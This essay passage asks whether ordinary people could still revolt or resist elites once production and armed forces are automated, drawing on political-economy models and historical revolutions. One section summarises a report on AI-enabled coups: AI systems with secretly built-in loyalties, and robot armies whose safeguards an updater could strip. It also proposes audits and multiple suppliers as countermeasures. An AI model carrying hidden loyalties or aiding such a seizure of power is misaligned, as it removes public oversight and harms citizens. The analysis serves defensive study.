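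Karl Marx expected something similar under ordinary capitalism. Slate Star Codex's *List Of Passages I Highlighted In My Copy Of Capital* (2018) quotes Piketty's account, in which Marx thought capital's share might rise until workers united in revolt. But wages began to rise in the last third of the nineteenth century, which changed the situation. Under full automation, higher wages could not prevent a revolt, but transfers could. If the citizens' share rose from 5 to 20 per cent, the chance of success they needed to make a revolt worthwhile would rise from 12.5 to 50 per cent. At 40 per cent, they would gain nothing even from certain victory.

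The model probably overstates how willing people would be to revolt in a very rich economy, because it includes only shares of income. Five per cent of an enormous output might pay for a long and comfortable life, and few people would risk that for eight times as much.

It also treats the citizens as a single group. One person who joins a revolt risks prison or death, adds almost nothing to its chance of success, and might share in the gains even if she stayed at home. Acemoglu allows for this by letting μ vary. In most years the citizens can't organise, so a revolt wouldn't benefit them, but occasionally they can, and the elite have to respond.

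### Why an elite might give people the vote

The elite can offer transfers but have little reason to keep paying once the danger has passed. Suppose the citizens' preferred tax would raise their share of income from 5 to 45 per cent, and they can threaten a revolt this year but only about one year in ten after that. If they value each year's income 5 per cent less than the previous year's, the offer is worth about as much to them as a constant share of 11 per cent. A revolt that was sure to succeed would give them 40 per cent, so they would reject the offer.

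Giving the majority the vote could prevent the revolt, because the majority could then set the tax every year and keep its 45 per cent. In *Our Argument*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) distinguish between de facto power, which comes from what a group can do by force, and de jure power, which comes from political institutions. Voting rights turn brief de facto power into de jure power, which lasts longer. The elite's other option is repression. Acemoglu and Robinson argue in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* that elites accept democracy when repression is costly and nobody believes their promises.

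Some historical evidence supports this theory. Naked Capitalism's *Democracy and the Threat of Revolution* (2015) notes that democratic reforms in Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands followed the 1848 revolutions in France and parts of Germany. But the reformers might have been imitating their neighbours rather than fearing a revolt at home. A study of England by Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck (2015) is more convincing because it compares places within one country. Farm workers rioted across much of southern England in 1830 and 1831. Constituencies with more riots nearby then gave more support to politicians who wanted to extend the vote, even though the voters were mostly well-off men.

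Automation could weaken each part of this bargain. Repression would be easier if it no longer required thousands of willing soldiers, and promises of transfers would be harder to believe. If the citizens in the example expected this to be the last year in which they could pose a threat, the same offer would be worth only 7 per cent.

The basic model assumes that democracy is irreversible, but *A Theory of Political Transitions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2001) allows for coups. Democracy redistributes income, which gives the elite a reason to stage a coup, so very unequal countries are less likely to stay democratic. A higher capital share could therefore make a revolt more attractive to people without votes and a coup more attractive to the rich.

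### Does inequality lead to civil war?

One commenter on thezvi's post argues that runaway inequality destroys the social compact that makes property rights enforceable, and that this usually leads to political violence. The statistical evidence for this is weaker than one might expect.

James Fearon and David Laitin (2003) studied 161 countries from 1945 to 1999, during which 127 civil wars began. Poverty, political instability, mountainous terrain and a large population helped to predict where wars began, but income inequality did not. Their explanation is that rebels can survive where the state is too weak to find and defeat them.

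Paul Collier and Anke Hoeffler (2004) reached a similar conclusion from nearly 80 civil wars between 1960 and 1999. Neither income inequality nor unequal landholding had a significant effect on the risk of civil war. Countries were at greater risk if few young men had gone to secondary school, if growth was slow, or if they depended heavily on exporting raw materials. Collier and Hoeffler argued that a rebellion needs recruits with few better options and some way to pay for the fighting.

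Both studies relied on poor data and measured inequality between individuals. Lars-Erik Cederman, Nils Weidmann and Kristian Gleditsch (2011) looked instead at inequality between ethnic groups. They combined maps of where groups lived with estimates of local economic output, and examined conflicts from 1991 to 2005. Groups much poorer or much richer than their country's average were more likely to fight the government. An ethnic group often has leaders, a territory and a shared sense of injustice, whereas people who share only a low income may have none of these.

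An automated economy might therefore be more dangerous if the division between owners and everyone else matched an existing one, such as region or religion. If poor people lived in every region and no longer met at work, they might find it harder to organise than factory workers did.

The lack of a link between income inequality and civil war is consistent with Acemoglu and Robinson's theory. In their model, an elite that sees a revolt coming will usually buy it off, so a very unequal country might have generous transfers and no war. Also, no country in these studies had an income Gini anywhere near 0.95. Still, the results suggest that rebels' chances of survival matter at least as much as their grievances, which weakens the case for expecting revolt to correct extreme inequality.

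Uprisings can also be nonviolent. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that aimed to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence for a territory. The nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 per cent of the time and the violent ones 26 per cent. Chenoweth and Stephan think this is mainly because nonviolent campaigns attract many more people, including friends and relatives of the soldiers who would have to suppress them.

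The comparison may overstate the advantage of nonviolence, since people might choose it where the government is already weak, and researchers may overlook peaceful movements that the police crushed early. Success has also become rarer. Chenoweth (2020) found that since 2010, fewer than 34 per cent of nonviolent campaigns had succeeded, compared with 8 per cent of violent ones. Average peak participation had also fallen, from 2.7 per cent of the population in the 1990s to 1.3 per cent. Mass participation would probably help even less against forces with no friends or relatives in the crowd.

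### Weak states and surplus elites

The sociologist Theda Skocpol argued in *States and Social Revolutions* (1979) that popular anger is too common to explain revolutions, which are rare. She compared France, Russia and China, and concluded that revolution came when pressure from stronger foreign rivals broke the old state. The French monarchy ran out of money after a series of wars, and the Russian army was losing the First World War. Once the state had broken down, peasants who had resented their landlords for generations could attack them with little fear of punishment.

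Skocpol's theory suggests that a government with an automated army would be safe from its own people until it went bankrupt, lost a war or split. But the theory is based on only three successful revolutions. Barbara Geddes (1990) pointed out that several Latin American countries had lost wars without having a revolution, while Mexico and Nicaragua had revolutions without losing a war. Iran's 1979 revolution also counted against the theory, because the shah had a large, well-equipped army that no foreign power had defeated. Skocpol accepted in 1982 that a mass movement had deliberately made that revolution.

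Peter Turchin, who studies long-run patterns in history, puts more emphasis on divisions within the elite. In his account, when wages fall relative to output, the rich get richer and more people acquire the money or education to compete for powerful positions, while the number of positions hardly grows. Some of the losers become leaders of the discontented poor, and the risk of violence rises further if the government is short of money. In 2010 he predicted a decade of growing instability in the United States and western Europe.

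That forecast looks good in hindsight, but one success is weak evidence for a theory about cycles that can last a century or more. Critics also complain that the term "surplus elites" is so vague that a researcher could find such people before almost any crisis. Still, Turchin's mechanism fits the early stages of automation well. If AI replaced lawyers, analysts and managers before it replaced plumbers and soldiers, many educated people would lose the careers they had trained for while the government still depended on human forces.

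### Why soldiers and strikers decided past revolutions

Russia had two uprisings a little over 11 years apart with very different results. In December 1905, workers in Moscow went on strike and built barricades. The authorities doubted the local garrison's loyalty and kept many of its soldiers in their barracks. But the strikers had failed to stop the railway from St Petersburg, and a loyal Guards regiment arrived by train. The army shelled the workers' district and the uprising collapsed. About a thousand people died.

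In March 1917, women from textile factories in Petrograd (now St Petersburg) walked out over bread shortages. Within a few days, more than 200,000 workers were on strike. Soldiers at first obeyed orders to fire on the crowds and killed dozens of people. The next morning, one of the regiments involved mutinied, and by evening tens of thousands of soldiers had joined the revolt. Railway workers obstructed the troops that the tsar sent to retake the city. He abdicated three days after the mutiny.

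People were angry in both years. In 1917, however, the garrison was full of recent conscripts who didn't want to go to the front, and the government could neither make them shoot nor quickly replace them. The strikes had brought crowds into the streets and stopped the factories, but they did not defeat the government until the soldiers changed sides.

Iran is an even better test of whether a government can ignore its people. The shah ran a rentier state, but he still needed oilfield workers. Their strike in late 1978 nearly stopped exports, and in February 1979 the armed forces declared themselves neutral. If machines had produced the oil and guarded the palace, the crowds protesting against the shah would have had much less power over him.

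### What could replace them?

Soldiers and officials can stop abuses without starting a revolution. An institution may avoid breaking the law because its employees would refuse to help or would tell the public. Fisher, in *Liberty by Design*, calls this kind of check an implicit guardrail. Full automation would remove the employees and, with them, the check. Trammell and Patel accept that revolutions may be much easier to suppress when a ruling elite has a robotic military that obeys even without popular support.

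The AI systems themselves might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. Designers could build them to obey the constitution rather than whoever was in charge, and a robot army built this way might refuse more reliably than frightened conscripts. This could be the best replacement for the soldier who refuses an order. But soldiers decide separately, and a ruler can't change all their minds overnight. If every robot ran the same software, whoever controlled the updates might remove the safeguard from all of them at once.

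People could also keep some direct control over production, for instance through the switch-off devices that Trammell and Ho discuss. These would work only if the authorities couldn't disable them or quickly build machines without them. A boycott would be weaker still, because people living on transfers from the owners would only be refusing to give some of the money back.

Foreign governments might help an uprising, as they often have. They would have their own reasons, and the citizens might end up exchanging one ruler for another.

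### Would the power to disrupt stay widespread?

Trammell and Patel suggest that ordinary people could draw power from their ability to cause destruction. That would give them a substitute for strikes. Their extreme example is a disgruntled worker who threatens to release a virus unless the rich pay him $100,000 a year, though they hope for something milder. Such blackmail is illegal, but they call that a political obstacle rather than a technological one.

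Jan Kulveit expects people to lose this kind of power too. In thezvi's summary of his argument, the human shares of capital and of the useful capability for violence both fall to zero, threats stop working as leverage, and people lose control of the state. One possible reason is that some threats, such as a disease that could kill millions of citizens but leave every robot factory running, would endanger people far more than an automated state.

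That reason is strongest if AI systems have taken over the government, and weaker if human oligarchs still rule, because they and their children could also catch the disease. The oligarchs might protect themselves better than everyone else, but they would have some incentive to make concessions.

The more serious problem is that almost no one would tolerate a threat big enough to frighten a government. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang warn in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that the spread of AI hackers and virologists would make it easier for rogue actors to cause catastrophe. If a million people could each cause a disaster, and each had a 1-in-100,000 chance of doing so in a given year, we would expect ten disasters a year. Ordinary citizens would probably demand that the government take this ability away from the public, and the surveillance needed to do so would also help the government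 suppress dissent.

Trammell and Ho mention a more attractive precedent, the American Founders' argument that widespread gun ownership protected neighbours as well as owners from oppression by the state. But an eighteenth-century farmer had a musket much like a soldier's, whereas a rifle would be far less effective against a fleet of armed drones.

Power over particular machines looks more promising than power over other people's lives, because citizens could use it to harm owners' interests without killing anyone.

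### Coups from the top

Automation would reduce the number of supporters a ruler needs, so the changes that make revolutions harder could also make coups easier. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers how a small group, or even one person, might use AI to seize power. The most likely plotters are the leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials.

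Human reluctance has defeated coups as well as helping revolutions. When hardliners tried to take over the Soviet Union in August 1991, they had tanks in Moscow, but elite troops would not storm the parliament building. The attempt collapsed within three days. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify three ways in which AI could remove this obstacle:

- Leaders could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems loyal only to them.
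- Someone could secretly build loyalty to themselves into systems that appeared to serve the public.
- A small group could have sole access to AI that was far better than anyone else's at strategy, weapons development or hacking.

Their report warns that this could happen even in established democracies. Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi (1997) found that no democracy had ever fallen in a country richer than Argentina was in 1975. But every rich democracy they studied depended on human soldiers and officials, so their finding is weak evidence about a country that doesn't.

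Forethought proposes that AI companies set and enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties, and share their most advanced systems with several other parties. It also proposes that governments increase their oversight of the companies and buy critical systems from several independent suppliers. If a plotter needed to corrupt three systems and had a 10 per cent chance with each, the chance of corrupting all three would be 0.1 per cent, provided the failures were independent. If all three suppliers had built on the same underlying model, the chance could be close to 10 per cent.

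Sharing access also makes dangerous capabilities available to more people, which worries Hendrycks and colleagues. The risk is smaller if access is shared with courts, legislatures and rival government agencies rather than with the general public.

A coup might be bad for private owners as well as for voters. A head of state who no longer needed support from business could confiscate fortunes, and an AI company's leaders could ignore their own shareholders. Rich people who welcomed the end of redistributive democracy might also lose the courts that protected them. Many owners therefore have a selfish reason to support limits on whoever controls the most powerful AI systems, though those who expected to control the systems themselves would not.

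### Is unrest likelier before or after full automation?

People would probably have the most reason to revolt after full automation, when the owners' share was highest, but they would probably be most able to revolt before then, while the army still needed soldiers and the economy still needed workers.

Whether a revolt is worthwhile also depends on what citizens expect to happen without one. Suppose they receive 25 per cent of income now, and a revolt would again destroy 60 per cent of output. If they expect to keep that share, they need a 62.5 per cent chance of success. But if they expect it to fall to 5 per cent in ten years, their future income is worth the same as a constant share of about 13 per cent, at the same discount rate as before, and a 33 per cent chance is enough. If they think their chance is 40 per cent today and will be 2 per cent after automation, a revolt is worthwhile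 now but won't be after automation.

The elite could remove this pressure by guaranteeing the citizens a share in advance. But the problem of promises returns, because everyone can see that the citizens won't be able to enforce the guarantee later. An elite that foresaw trouble might instead hurry to automate the police and army first.

Other evidence also suggests that revolt is most likely during the transition to superintelligence. In Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, revolt is most likely when people have little to lose, as in a recession, and a wave of job losses could have the same effect. Turchin's surplus elites would be most numerous while professional jobs were disappearing. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* suggests that inequality may grow rapidly just before superintelligence arrives and then stop growing. If so, the sharpest losses would come while people could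 still do something about them.

Workers in the last jobs to be automated might even gain bargaining power for a while. If a few thousand technicians were all that kept the chip factories running, a strike by them could cost the owners more than a general strike does today. But there would be so few of them that the owners could afford to prevent a strike by making them all rich.

During the transition, strikes, riots and victories for radical parties seem much more likely than the overthrow of a rich state. In a democracy, people who can vote for higher taxes have little reason to risk their lives, and governments often respond to riots with money. These lesser upheavals could still matter greatly if they produced lasting rights to income and control before the armed forces stopped needing people.

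After full automation, a popular revolt seems unlikely to succeed as long as the people and AI systems in control stay united. If they split, ordinary citizens might be able to bargain with one side by offering their support. They would have to offer something that robots couldn't, such as legitimacy in the eyes of other people, and the winner would have to care about it.
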